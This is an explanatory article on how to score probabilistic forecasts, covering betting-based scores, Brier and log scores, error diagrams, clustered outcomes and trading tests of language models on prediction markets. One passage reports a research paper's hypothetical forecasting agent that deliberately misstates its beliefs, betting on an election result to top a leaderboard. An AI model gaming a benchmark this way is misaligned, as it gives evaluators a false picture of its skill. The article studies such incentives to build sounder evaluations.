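The forecaster who exaggerates earns four times as much as the one who is exactly right. With these two rivals, any report between 30% and 50% would earn more than the truth. With nine rivals averaging the same 20%, any report from 30% up to 100% would. The forecaster furthest from the others on the same side as the truth earns the most, and adding forecasters makes the problem worse.

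With two forecasters, the one closer to the truth always expects to win, and Serafini and colleagues class that case as proper. But the size of the win is biased, because honesty doesn't give the highest expected return. If the true chance is 0.1% and the rival says 0.4%, an honest forecaster expects to win 0.00090 credits, while one who says 0% expects to win 0.00100.

This matters when researchers have several models bet in turn against a common baseline and rank them by their winnings, as some have done. Serafini and colleagues give an example with 10,000 map squares, where one forecast gives each square a 0.1% chance of a quake, a second gives a third of that, and the baseline gives 0.5%. They prefer a forecast only if a confidence interval for the score difference excludes zero. Suppose the first forecast is exactly right, so that about 10 squares have a quake. Comparing winnings against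 the baseline then leads them to prefer the wrong forecast a third of the time, and the right one less than once in 10,000 trials. The wrong forecast wins under the Brier and log scores, or when the two forecasts bet directly against each other, only if fewer than two squares have a quake, which almost never happens.

The fault remains even with more data. *A note on the ranking of earthquake forecasts* (Molchan, 2016) compares three forecast maps for quakes that fall evenly along a line. One map is flat and therefore correct, one puts every quake in the first 70% of the line, and one puts every quake in the final 25%. With very many quakes and very small cells, the parimutuel score averages +0.235 per quake for the 70% map and +0.165 for the correct one, even though 30% of quakes strike where the 70% map gives them no chance.

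Alarms score badly for a different reason. *Comment on "Assessing CN earthquake predictions in Italy"* (Molchan, Peresan and colleagues, 2017) examines a parimutuel test of CN, another alarm algorithm. The testers divided 224 months into two-month bins and treated each alarm as a 100% forecast for every bin it covered. In northern Italy, CN's alarms covered 36% of the time and caught four of the five target quakes, so on the error diagram its hit rate exceeded the fraction of time covered by 0.44. Its parimutuel score was still −32.7, because a hit could earn less than one credit, while each of the roughly 36 alarm bins without a quake lost a full credit. The score therefore measured how long the alarms lasted, and with one-month bins the loss would have nearly doubled.

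The problem comes partly from how the testers read the alarms, since nobody who issues a long alarm means that a quake is certain in every two-month period within it. The comment ends by quoting Zhuang himself: "It seems to me that forecasting and betting should be separated".

### Betting for long-run growth

A small change to the bet restores the incentive to forecast honestly. The fixed-odds score adds up credits as if the forecaster always had another one to stake, but a real gambler has a fortune that grows or shrinks. Suppose the gambler stakes the whole fortune on each event, a share p on "yes" and 1 − p on "no", at the baseline's odds. The fortune is multiplied by p/p0 if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − p0) if it doesn't. The bets are the same as before, but their results now multiply instead of adding.

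Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these multipliers. The logarithms are ln(p/p0) and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0)), the same quantities as the information gain in the section on baselines. A gambler therefore maximizes long-run growth by betting the probability it believes. This is the *Kelly criterion*, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly.

Equal holdings of "yes" and "no" cancel out, so the gambler can stake (p − p0)/(1 − p0) of the fortune on "yes" and keep the rest, with the same effect as splitting the whole fortune between the two. With a belief of 30% and a baseline of 20%, the stake is 12.5% of the fortune. The table compares five reports when the true chance is 30%.

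| Report | Expected credits per bet | Average log growth per bet | Typical fortune after 100 bets, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the baseline) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30% (the truth) | +0.0625 | +0.028 | 17 |
| 40% | +0.125 | +0.007 | 1.9 |
| 60% | +0.25 | −0.156 | 0.0000002 |
| 100% | +0.5 | minus infinity | 0 |

Ranking forecasters by their average credits favors those who exaggerate their confidence the most. Their average is high only because of the rare runs in which every event happens, and almost all of them are bankrupt by the hundredth bet.

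Scoring by growth instead of expected profit also changes which forecasts look best. A forecaster who knows that an event given a one-in-a-thousand chance really has a two-in-a-thousand chance expects to gain one credit per bet at fixed odds. One who knows that a supposedly fair coin will land heads 90% of the time expects to gain 0.8. But the first forecaster's information gain is only 0.0004 nats per question, compared with 0.37 for the second, because the rare event almost never provides a chance to profit. Molchan recommends the logarithmic version of the parimutuel score, which never ranks the true model below a wrong one in the long run.

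A forecaster who beats the market on the expected log score also makes a profit on average from Kelly betting, if trading is free. A forecaster who beats the market only on the Brier score can lose money. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible outcomes, whose true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The market's probabilities are 80%, 10% and 10%, and the forecaster's are 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecaster has the better expected Brier score, but Kelly betting loses 28% of the stake on average. The forecaster's expected log score is 0.64 nats worse than the market's, because it gave only 4% to the most likely outcome.

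But the warning about overconfidence is sound. Gu and colleagues simulated several betting strategies using AI models' forecasts. Their published comparisons for five of the strongest agents imply that full Kelly betting lost everything for four of them and multiplied the fifth's money about 13 times. The researchers attribute such swings to the strategy's sensitivity to miscalibrated probabilities.

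### Trading profits as a test of language models

Prediction markets let researchers run this experiment for real, with the market price as the baseline and money as the score.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses a simple version called Average Return, which bets $1 in each market on whichever side the model's probability favours relative to its price. Because the stake is fixed, neither exaggeration nor precision increases the return. If "yes" costs 20 cents, forecasts of 21% and 99% lead to the same bet and the same return.

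Letting the stake grow with the disagreement brings back the reward for exaggeration. Write b for the market price, and suppose an agent buys 2(p − b) "yes" contracts, or the equivalent in "no" contracts when p is below b. Gu and colleagues show that, before trading costs, its profit is

(market's Brier score − agent's Brier score) + (p − b)².

The first part is the Alpha Score that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use. The second part is a bonus for disagreeing with the market, and it is never negative. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the agent says 90%. The agent is much further from the truth than the market, so its expected Alpha Score is −0.08. But the bonus is 0.16, so its expected total is 0.08, compared with 0.02 if it had honestly said 60%.

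Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for the exchange Kalshi, found this in practice when they simulated trades on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models. Most models lost money. The table shows results for five of the best, as percentages of the money spent.

| Agent | Accuracy against the market | Bonus for disagreeing | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
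| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5, one prompt | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.5, another prompt | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3 |

Both versions of GPT-5.5 forecast worse than the market but still made a profit in the simulation, although the last return could easily be luck. Gemini made the most money, but Claude had a slightly larger edge in accuracy.

Trading with real money has gone worse. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. Every model lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where the same models could trade for the last four weeks of that period, they lost 1.1% on average, and one never traded.

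Forecasting skill alone cannot explain such a large difference between the two exchanges. On Kalshi, the models chose from a fixed list of markets, and between 71% and 97% of the positions they held to the end concerned the weather. On Polymarket, they could search for any market, and they traded far less. So the Kalshi result mostly shows that these models were poor at trading on temperatures and snowfall against professionals.

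Trading costs also affect the result. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents. An agent that buys at 50 cents and sells at 48 loses 4% without any forecasting error, and if it did this with its whole account five times, it would lose 18%. The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early. Many of their orders also went unfilled because nobody would trade at the models' prices, so some correct forecasts earned nothing.

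The share of winning bets also doesn't separate skill from the price of the bets. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71% of the bets it held to the end and lost 1.85% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost only 0.09%. Grok's Kalshi account was up 15.5% on 6 February. Five days later it lost 9% in an afternoon, when several related bets failed at once.

Position size and the choice of markets can change trading results even when the forecasts stay the same. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replayed trades with the forecaster held constant and found that rules for selecting markets, sizing bets and limiting risk improved the results, though the sample was small. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), another replay test, an agent built on the small model GPT-4.1 nano lost 2.8%. An agent that traded at random lost less, mainly because it traded less. A rule that follows price swings and makes no forecasts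 gained 1.7%, mostly from one volatile stretch of Bitcoin trading.

A large profit can depend on a few trades. Gu and colleagues ran a Gemini 3 agent on Kalshi for 26 days, and it turned $200 into $361, a gain of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%.

Profit is the right measure of whether an agent can make money after costs. An evaluator can measure how well it forecasts by having it record a probability and the current price before it decides whether to trade in each market, including those it skips. The information gain of those probabilities over the prices then doesn't depend on stakes, unfilled orders or when the agent sold.

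## One set of forecasts under every score

The same forecasts can rank first under one score and last under another. An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows how.

Suppose three agents forecast deadly riots in ten regions over ten weeks. That makes 100 cells, one for each region in each week, and each cell either has a riot or doesn't. The scorer's baseline gives every cell a 0.05 chance of a riot, which makes five expected riots. The true chance is 0.2 in twenty cells and 0.0125 in the other eighty, which also makes five expected riots. Four riots then break out in the high-risk cells and one in a low-risk cell. These are exactly the expected numbers, so no agent is lucky or unlucky.

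Agent A says there will be a riot somewhere in these ten weeks. When the scorer asks for a probability for each cell, A gives 0.05 everywhere. Agent B gives the true chances, 0.2 for twenty of the cells and 0.0125 for the rest. Agent C picks out the same twenty cells but exaggerates, giving them 0.95 and the rest 0.01.

### Hits and accuracy

A's claim comes true, so A's hit rate is 100%. But under the baseline, the chance of at least one riot was already 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and a one-credit bet on the claim at fixed odds would win 0.006 credits. If the scorer treats B's and C's higher forecasts as warnings, only four of each agent's 20 warnings come true.

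Counting correct answers cell by cell is no better. If any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", every forecast from A and B counts as a "no", and both are right 95% of the time, while C is right 83%. This ranks C last but leaves A and B tied.

### The Brier score

The mean Brier scores come from four kinds of cell: high-risk with a riot (4 cells), high-risk without (16), low-risk with a riot (1) and low-risk without (79). A's forecast is the same in every cell, so its mean score needs only two terms, one for cells with a riot and one for cells without.

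A: (5 × 0.95² + 95 × 0.05²)/100 = 0.0475

B: (4 × 0.8² + 16 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.9875² + 79 × 0.0125²)/100 = 0.0419

C: (4 × 0.05² + 16 × 0.95² + 1 × 0.99² + 79 × 0.01²)/100 = 0.1544

The order is right, but B's lead over A is only 0.0056, which is the credit B earns for telling the cells apart. Riots occur in 5% of cells, so r(1 − r) is 0.0475, and A scores exactly that because it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between cells. C earns the same credit as B but has a penalty of 0.1125 for poor calibration.

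Without a baseline, A's score looks excellent. It converts to a Brier Index of 78.2, while the superforecasters scored 70.6 on much harder questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes the same point about raw Brier scores and compares them with base rates on 3,000 Polymarket questions.

Differences in Brier score shrink as events get rarer. Serafini and colleagues took a five-year earthquake forecast for 8,993 map squares in and around Italy, assumed it was exactly right, and compared it with a copy that had every probability multiplied by the same factor. The correct forecast led by an average of 0.0000026 per square on their doubled Brier score and 0.00031 on the log score. Over the whole map, the log score lead adds up to 2.8 nats, which means the correct forecast gave the actual outcome about 17 times the probability that the copy did.

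The log score can also detect such a difference with less data. In the 10,000-square test from the last section, a confidence interval on the log score favoured the correct forecast over one three times too low 30% of the time, against 21% for the Brier score. The other results were almost all undecided. When the lower forecast was correct, each rule identified it only 15% of the time.

### Information gain and credits

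The next table adds up information gain and fixed-odds credits over the same four kinds of cell. Because A copies the baseline, it gets zero in every row.

| Cells | Number | B, nats | C, nats | B, credits | C, credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, riot | 4 | +5.55 | +11.78 | +12.00 | +72.00 |
| High-risk, no riot | 16 | −2.75 | −47.11 | −2.53 | −15.16 |
| Low-risk, riot | 1 | −1.39 | −1.61 | −0.75 | −0.80 |
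| Low-risk, no riot | 79 | +3.06 | +3.26 | +3.12 | +3.33 |
| **Total** | **100** | **+4.47** | **−33.68** | **+11.84** | **+59.37** |

For example, B's first entry is 4 × ln(0.2/0.05), or 5.55 nats, and 4 × (0.2/0.05 − 1), or 12 credits.

The scores give opposite results because of C's 16 false alarms. These lower C's information gain by 47 nats but lose it only 15 credits, because a bettor can't lose more than one credit on a cell, while each hit earns 18. If C forecast 100% and 0% instead, it would earn even more credits, 63.2, but its information gain would be minus infinity. If the agents instead staked their whole fortunes on each cell in turn, B's would grow 87-fold and C's would shrink to about two quadrillionths of its starting value.

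B's lead still depends partly on luck. Even if B's forecasts were the true probabilities and the riots occurred independently of one another, B's total information gain would be negative about 9% of the time.

Scoring only the cells where something happened would also put C first, with 10.2 nats against B's 4.2. Zechar and Zhuang report a similar result from the five-year Californian earthquake experiment. A forecast by Ebel and colleagues had the highest return of its class in the cells where earthquakes occurred, but a net loss over all cells, because it forecast far too many earthquakes. Adding up an agent's probabilities quickly shows whether it forecasts too many events. C's add up to 19.8 riots, and A's and B's each add up to five.

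Sharing a pot also ranks the agents in the wrong order. If only A and B play, B, which forecasts the true chances, wins 1.96 credits from A, which forecasts only the average rate. When C joins, A finishes first with +4.8, B gets +3.8 and C loses 8.6. C's exaggerated forecasts raise the average forecast for the high-risk cells to 0.4, twice the true chance, and the agent furthest below that average gains most from the 16 cells where nothing happens. Serafini and colleagues warn that changing one forecaster in the pool can reverse the order of two others.

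### The error diagram

A treats all cells alike, so its only alarm covers all of them. Its coverage is 1 and its miss rate is 0, which puts it at the bottom end of the no-skill diagonal. B's and C's alarms each cover 20 of the 100 equally weighted cells and miss one of the five riots, so both have a coverage of 0.2 and a miss rate of 0.2. Random alarms with that coverage would catch at least four of the five riots only 0.7% of the time.

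B and C get the same point because they rank the cells in the same order. They would also share a ROC curve, which is closely related to the diagram and plots the share of events caught against the share of non-events wrongly flagged. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) lists this reliance on rank among the curve's basic properties.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) therefore describes the ROC curve as showing potential predictive power. C has this potential, since replacing its 0.95 and 0.01 with the observed frequencies, 4 in 20 and 1 in 80, gives exactly B's forecasts. A developer who learned those frequencies from earlier questions could turn C into a good forecaster, but could not do the same for A.

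*On earthquake predictability measurement* goes further and derives the information score from the error diagram. This may seem odd when B and C share a diagram and differ by 38 nats. The diagram gives the score that an agent's ranking would earn with well-calibrated probabilities. Here the alarms hold 80% of the riots in 20% of the expected total, and the other cells hold 20% in 80%, so the score per riot is about

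0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.83 nats.

B's actual gain is 0.89 nats per riot, slightly higher because the formula treats the cells as very small. C's is −6.7.

### The results side by side

| Score | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of claims or warnings | 100% | 20% | 20% | A |
| Correct yes-or-no answers | 95% | 95% | 83% | A and B |
| Mean Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0475 | 0.0419 | 0.1544 | B |
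| Total information gain, nats | 0 | +4.47 | −33.7 | B |
| Information gain, riot cells only | 0 | +4.2 | +10.2 | C |
| Error diagram (coverage, miss rate) | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) | B and C |
| Average return on $1 a cell | $1.00 | $1.63 | $1.63 | B and C |
| Fixed-odds credits | 0 | +11.8 | +59.4 | C |
| Shared pot, credits | +4.8 | +3.8 | −8.6 | A |

The average return assumes that an agent can buy "yes" at 5 cents and "no" at 95 cents. B and C make the same trades, so their returns are equal.

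Real agents differ less than these three, but their ranking still depends on which score is used. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compares five models on 1,367 prediction-market events that had resolved by October 2025. GPT-5 had the best Brier score (0.184) and the best return (94 cents on the dollar). Claude Sonnet 4 was third on the Brier score but the best calibrated, and Grok 4 was second on the Brier score but fourth on returns. Most neighbouring Brier scores differed by less than their margins of error, so some of the changes in rank may be due to chance. The market's Brier score was 0.187, better than every model's except GPT-5's.

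### Choosing a score

| What the agent gives | Main score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for every listed question | Information gain over a baseline fixed in advance | Brier score, and expected against actual number of events |
| A range or a full distribution | Interval score or CRPS, minus the baseline's score on the same question | Coverage and average width |
| Alarms over an agreed territory | Error diagram, with coverage counted in expected events | Chance of doing as well by luck, and share of alarms that came true |
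| Scattered claims | Information gain if the claims have probabilities, fixed-odds credits if they don't | The baseline for each claim, and the total without the biggest win |

Whether to use the log or Brier score for probabilities depends partly on what the forecasts are for. Serafini and colleagues suggest the log score when a probability above or below some threshold triggers a public alarm, because overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score when overconfidence is less dangerous. Reporting both guards against one bad record deciding the result. An agent that gave a 0.01% chance of a riot in the low-risk cell where one was recorded would lose 6.2 nats there, more than B's entire gain, so the scorer should check that the riot really happened.

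Ranges need a baseline too. If past price changes suggest a 90% range of $62 to $92 for next month's oil price, the baseline scores 30 whenever the price lands inside it. An agent that forecasts $70 to $80 beats the baseline by 20 if the price lands in the agent's range and loses by 80 if the price is $85. The software package `scores` includes a function for the interval score.

An error diagram pools the whole territory, and Molchan and Romashkova caution that this can hide areas where a method doesn't work. With enough events, the scorer can draw one diagram per region. Credits add little when every alarm has the same baseline, since the total then depends only on the number of hits and false alarms. If B and C issued their 20 high-risk cells as plain alarms, each would earn 4 × 19 − 16 = 60 credits.

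The error diagram doesn't work for scattered claims, and neither does the R-score, a common measure that subtracts the false alarm rate from the hit rate. Zechar and Zhuang point out that the R-score is always zero for a forecaster who never calls a place safe, because both rates are then 1. Fixed-odds credits avoid this problem, but only plain "yes" claims should earn them, given how C scored with them. For claims with probabilities, information gain needs only a baseline for the window named.

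That baseline has to cover whatever window the forecaster chooses. The RichterX platform, which Zhang and colleagues describe in their review of AI in earthquake forecasting, does this with a version of the ETAS model that gives a probability for any combination of place, period and magnitude. Members of the public submit predictions and compete against the model. Someone scoring an AI agent's occasional warnings about riots or price crashes would need a similar model to put a probability on each warning's window before the outcome is known.

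## Allowing for outcomes that come in clusters

Even with a sound baseline for every window, a scorer can go wrong by treating linked outcomes as independent. Outcomes form a *cluster* when they tend to go the same way because they share a cause. For example, a large earthquake sets off aftershocks, and a presidential election can settle forty questions about tariffs, appointments and student loans in one night. If a parliament confirms a prime minister in March, the questions "by April?", "by May?" and "by June?" all resolve yes. When a benchmark asks the same question on ten dates, one event may decide all ten answers.

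Clustered outcomes cause two problems in scoring. If the baseline ignores clustering, a forecaster earns credit just for noticing that one event often follows another. A better baseline fixes this. If the scorer counts forty linked outcomes as forty independent pieces of evidence, a ranking looks much firmer than it is. This happens even with a perfect baseline, so the scorer also has to correct the margin of error.

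### A simple rule that looks skilful

In *Testing earthquake predictions*, the statisticians Brad Luen and Philip Stark tested a rule that anyone could follow. Whenever a quake of magnitude 5.5 or more occurs anywhere in the world, the rule predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. They applied it to 2,013 quakes from 2000 to 2004. It correctly predicted 85 of them, about 4%, with alarms that covered at most 0.036% of the area and time studied. That count excludes quakes that followed a larger one nearby, and so excludes most ordinary aftershocks. Including those quakes would have raised the total to 320.

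Luen and Stark then ran a test that is common in the field. They kept the alarms fixed and shuffled the dates of the quakes among their locations 1,000 times, counting the hits each time. No shuffle gave more than 48 hits, so by the usual standard the chance of doing this well by luck is below one in a thousand.

The rule passes because the shuffling breaks up the clusters. In the real record, a second quake often strikes soon after the first and close to it, within an alarm already in effect. In the shuffled record, the second quake could strike at any time. The test also holds the alarms fixed, although the rule would have issued different alarms if the quakes had come on different dates. Luen and Stark would rather keep the quakes on their real dates and compare a forecaster's record with that of a simple rule like theirs. They point out that a meteorologist who can't beat "if it rains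 today, it will rain tomorrow" is of little use.

A Greek group called VAN claimed to predict quakes from electrical signals in the ground. Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, found the group's record formally successful, but attributed the success either to rules adjusted after the event or to quakes not striking at random. Michael (1997), in *Testing prediction methods*, tested a method based on very-low-frequency radio waves against three simulated earthquake histories. The more clustering a simulation had, the less significant the method's record became. A test with too little clustering can therefore show that a method fails, but not that it works.

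### Removing aftershocks or modelling them

One remedy is to delete the aftershocks before scoring, which seismologists call *declustering*. The most common version deletes every smaller quake within a set time and distance of a larger one. The scorer then treats the remaining main shocks as independent and uses the ordinary formulas.

Nobody knows for certain which quakes are aftershocks. Mizrahi, Nandan and Wiemer (2020), in *The Effect of Declustering on the Size Distribution of Mainshocks*, applied several standard methods to Californian quakes since 1980. The least aggressive method gave a rate of main shocks 6.1 times that of the most aggressive, so the same forecast might face 20 target quakes or more than 120. After removing suspected aftershocks, researchers usually check whether the remaining quakes look random in time, and *Earthquake Declustering Using Supervised Machine Learning*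 (2025) still relies on such tests. But a method can pass them by deleting too much. *Characterization of the tail of the distribution of earthquake magnitudes* (2008) kept 4,193 of 8,102 quakes worldwide. In *Limits of Declustering Methods for Disentangling Exogenous from Endogenous Events* (2009), one method labelled about 23% of simulated events as triggered by others, even though every event was independent.

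Declustering also distorts the mix of sizes, because small quakes are more likely to be deleted than large ones. Mizrahi and colleagues found that it lowered the rate at which quakes become rarer with size by up to 30%. They saw a similar drop in simulated catalogues with a known rate, so declustering itself causes at least part of the drop. If the true pattern were one quake of magnitude 7 or more for every 100 of magnitude 5 or more, a 30% drop would make it look like about one in 25. A scorer who extrapolated from small main shocks to large ones would set the baseline about four times too high.

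The other remedy is to keep every quake and use a baseline that models the clustering, such as the ETAS model from the section on baselines. Luen and Stark's rule would earn little or nothing against that baseline. Mizrahi and colleagues also cite earlier research arguing that only forecasts of all quakes can be tested objectively, because a forecast of main shocks has to be tested against a list of main shocks, and the method for making that list is somewhat arbitrary.

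Luen and Stark are sceptical of models too. Large quakes are so rare that there is too little data to tell one model from another, and modellers often fill the gap with patterns fitted in other parts of the world. That is a good reason to report a simple rule alongside the model. Modelling is still the better default for scoring, because the scorer can publish each p0 in advance and anyone can check it afterwards. With declustering, the scorer can decide which events count only after they have happened, because even an expert can't tell at the time whether a quake is a main shock or a foreshock of a larger one.

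The same choice comes up with news events. Suppose a region has a deadly riot in 10% of weeks overall, but in 40% of weeks that follow a week with a riot and 6.7% of other weeks. An agent that knows only whether there was a riot last week, and forecasts 40% or 6.7% accordingly, gains an average of 3.7 nats per hundred forecasts over a flat 10% baseline. That is close to the 4.5 that agent B gained in the last section by knowing the true chances. Against a baseline that also uses last week's riots, the agent gains nothing. The scorer should give the baseline everything that was public when the forecast was due, including the latest events.

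Counting a wave of riots as one event is the equivalent of removing aftershocks. This works when a source marks the beginning and end of each wave, as with the rule that a country already at war is removed from the list. Without such a source, someone has to decide whether a riot in a second city belongs to the same wave, and that person may already know which forecaster each answer would help.

### How much evidence a cluster holds

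False certainty can be measured. Suppose a scorer averages n scores that fall into clusters of m questions, and any two scores in a cluster have a correlation of r. Let s² be the variance of one score. The total for a cluster has a variance of

m × s² × (1 + (m − 1)r),

because each score adds its own variance and also a shared part with each of the other m − 1. Dividing the number of questions by the factor in the last brackets gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise average:

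n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For 200 questions in clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so they count as about 36 independent questions.

| Correlation within clusters of ten | Effective size of 200 questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 105 |
| 0.25 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 1 | 20 |

Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a correlation of 0.1 within clusters of 25 reduces a sample's effective size to about 29% of its nominal size. The paper adds that putting this effective size into a formula for independent yes-or-no results gives only an approximation.

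Clustering can change a conclusion by reducing the effective sample size. Suppose one agent beats another by an average of 0.06 nats per question over 200 questions, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. If the questions are independent, the 95% interval for the true lead runs from 0.005 to 0.115. If clustering reduces the effective sample size to 36, the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.19, so it no longer excludes a lead of zero.

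The formula assumes clusters of equal size, and using the average size can give a badly wrong answer when sizes differ. Suppose 160 of the 200 questions are independent and one election settles the other forty, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. There are then 161 clusters with an average size of 1.24, so the formula gives an effective size of 178. Adding up the variances directly gives 41, because the forty election questions, a fifth of the total, cause most of the uncertainty in the average.

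### Betting on the shared cause

A shared cause also gives forecasters a reason to gamble. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a hypothetical agent in September 2024 forecasting political events in 2025. An honest agent would weigh what would follow from each result of the November election, but an agent that wants to rank first should pick a winner and answer every question as if the result were known, because a correct guess would improve all of its answers at once.

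In the paper's coin example, a hidden fair coin decides before a long series of flips whether they will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. An honest agent that always gives heads a 50% chance has an average log score of −0.69 either way. A gambler that always gives heads a two-thirds chance averages −0.64 if the flips favour heads and −0.87 if they favour tails. The gambler does worse on average, at −0.75, but beats the honest agent half the time. If a second gambler always gives heads a one-third chance, the honest agent almost never has the best score in a long series.

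A table ranking many agents on one period is therefore likely to put a lucky one at the top and overstate its skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* says it is unclear whether language models bet like this, since their answers to related questions are often inconsistent. But the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted arranging his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

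The paper's remedy is to test agents over several separate periods, with different forecast dates as well as different outcome dates, so that the result of any one election is uncertain in only one period. A gambler has a 1 in 16 chance of calling four evenly matched elections correctly.

### Paired differences and whole clusters

Most of the variation in forecasting scores comes from the questions. Murphy ran 12 versions of a forecasting system on 400 ForecastBench questions, five times each. The choice of question explained 62.2% of the variance in the scores, and the choice of system explained 2.7%. The remaining 35.1% came from differences between runs and from systems that suited some questions better than others. An agent could well gain more from drawing easy questions than from being the better system.

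Comparing two agents question by question cancels the difficulty they share. If both scores have variance s² and a correlation of c across questions, their difference has variance 2s²(1 − c). At the 0.91 correlation in FutureSearch's test, a paired comparison needs about an eleventh as many questions as one that gives each agent its own set. The reduction is usually smaller. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models on question-answering tests and found that pairing cut the required sample by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns that several popular calculators give the sample size for one of two separate groups, so multiplying that figure by 1 − c gives only half the questions needed.

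Pairing doesn't remove clusters. If two agents disagree about who will win an election, the differences between their scores on all forty related questions will move together. The scorer can handle this by resampling whole clusters, a method called the *cluster bootstrap*:

1. Before any forecasts come in, give every question a cluster label. Questions belong together if one event could settle several of them, and repeats of the same question always do. If a question fits two clusters, merge them.
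2. Score both agents on the same questions and subtract.
3. Draw clusters at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original test. A cluster drawn twice counts twice. Work out the average difference, then repeat the whole draw 10,000 times.
4. Report the range that holds the middle 95% of those averages, and the number of clusters.

*MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading text, does this with 489 clusters, each made up of questions from the same source. It uses the same 10,000 draws for every model, so the comparisons stay paired.

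The method needs many clusters. With only five, there are just 126 different sets to draw, and the interval can be narrow by chance. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports narrow intervals from five datasets and warns against taking them as a sign of a large effective sample. A scorer with five clusters should show the five results separately.

Murphy's 400 questions include 45 repeats from an earlier date, and many resolve at several dates, which gives 791 outcomes in all. Its main comparisons with outside rivals resample these outcomes one at a time, and the paper acknowledges that this misses the links between dates. Later tests in the same paper resample whole questions.

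The weather questions are a harder case. Forty of the questions ask whether a French weather station will be warmer on a later date than on the day of the forecast. The stations' temperatures have an average correlation of 0.93, though part of that comes from the seasons. With two forecast dates and three later dates for each, about 120 outcomes depend on at most six changes in the weather over France. Murphy's system scored 60.8 on these questions and a rival scored 51.0. Resampling whole questions would still treat neighbouring stations as separate evidence, so a scorer should put all the stations for one pair of dates in the same cluster.

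### How many questions it takes

The same variances tell a scorer how large a test to run. The number of independent questions needed is

n = (2.49/edge)² × (variance of one paired difference),

where the edge is the true average lead. The 2.49 gives an 80% chance of detecting the edge while allowing a 5% chance of a false positive. A test that looks for a lead in either direction needs 2.80 instead, which adds about a quarter to the sample.

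Nechepurenko and Shuvalov apply this to the Alpha Score, an agent's lead over the market price. If the true chance is q, the market price is b and the agent's forecast is p, the variance of that lead on one question is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². They assume q = 0.5 and an agent that differs from the market by 15 percentage points, which gives a variance of 0.0225.

| True edge on the Brier score | Independent questions | With seven questions a round, correlation 0.2 |
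|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 123 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 766 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 3,062 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 12,247 |

The last column applies the cluster factor, 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume independent outcomes in their figures, but they acknowledge that several markets on one election would not be independent and suggest resampling in blocks.

The number of questions needed rises steeply in the table partly because the disagreement stays at 15 points while the edge shrinks. An agent with an edge of 0.01 would then disagree strongly with the market but often be wrong. If an agent always gives the true chance, its edge equals the square of its disagreement with the market, so an edge of 0.01 goes with a disagreement of only ten points. Detecting that edge takes about 620 independent questions instead of 1,392.

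Clusters can make published rankings less reliable even when samples are large. Kotawala checked whether MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 exam-style questions, was large enough to detect gaps as small as those between neighbouring models in its top ten. Four of the nine gaps were too small to detect if the questions were independent. Grouping the questions by their 14 subjects raised that to six.

### Counting linked events

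The simplest way to stop a cluster from dominating is to average the scores within it and count it once. This gives the cluster too little weight when its questions also test separate knowledge. Metaculus gives the example of asking whether mpox would reach each of 15 countries. The outcomes depend heavily on whether the disease spreads at all, but predicting which countries it will reach still takes skill, so the group should count as more than one question but fewer than 15.

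Metaculus therefore proposed weights for its 2024 contest between bots. A question counts fully the first time, half the second time, a third the third time, and so on. In a group of N logically related questions, each has a weight of

log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1),

so three questions together count as 1.5 and 64 count as about six. Judgment decides the weights for questions that are merely similar. About 60% of the questions ended up with weights between 0.4 and 0.6. The weighting moved one bot from 13th to sixth, largely because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as one and a half. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th.

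Weights also make the average more precise. When one election settled forty of 200 questions, equal weights gave an effective sample size of 41. Metaculus's formula gives each election question a weight of 0.13, which raises the effective sample size to 157, close to the maximum of 162. The formula for repeated questions can give them too much weight. A question asked on ten dates gets a total weight of 2.9, but if the scores have a correlation of 0.9, they provide only as much information as 1.1 independent questions.

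Choosing questions whose outcomes aren't linked is better still. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* describes how Metaculus hand-picked the questions for its professional forecasters to cover varied themes and avoid linked outcomes.

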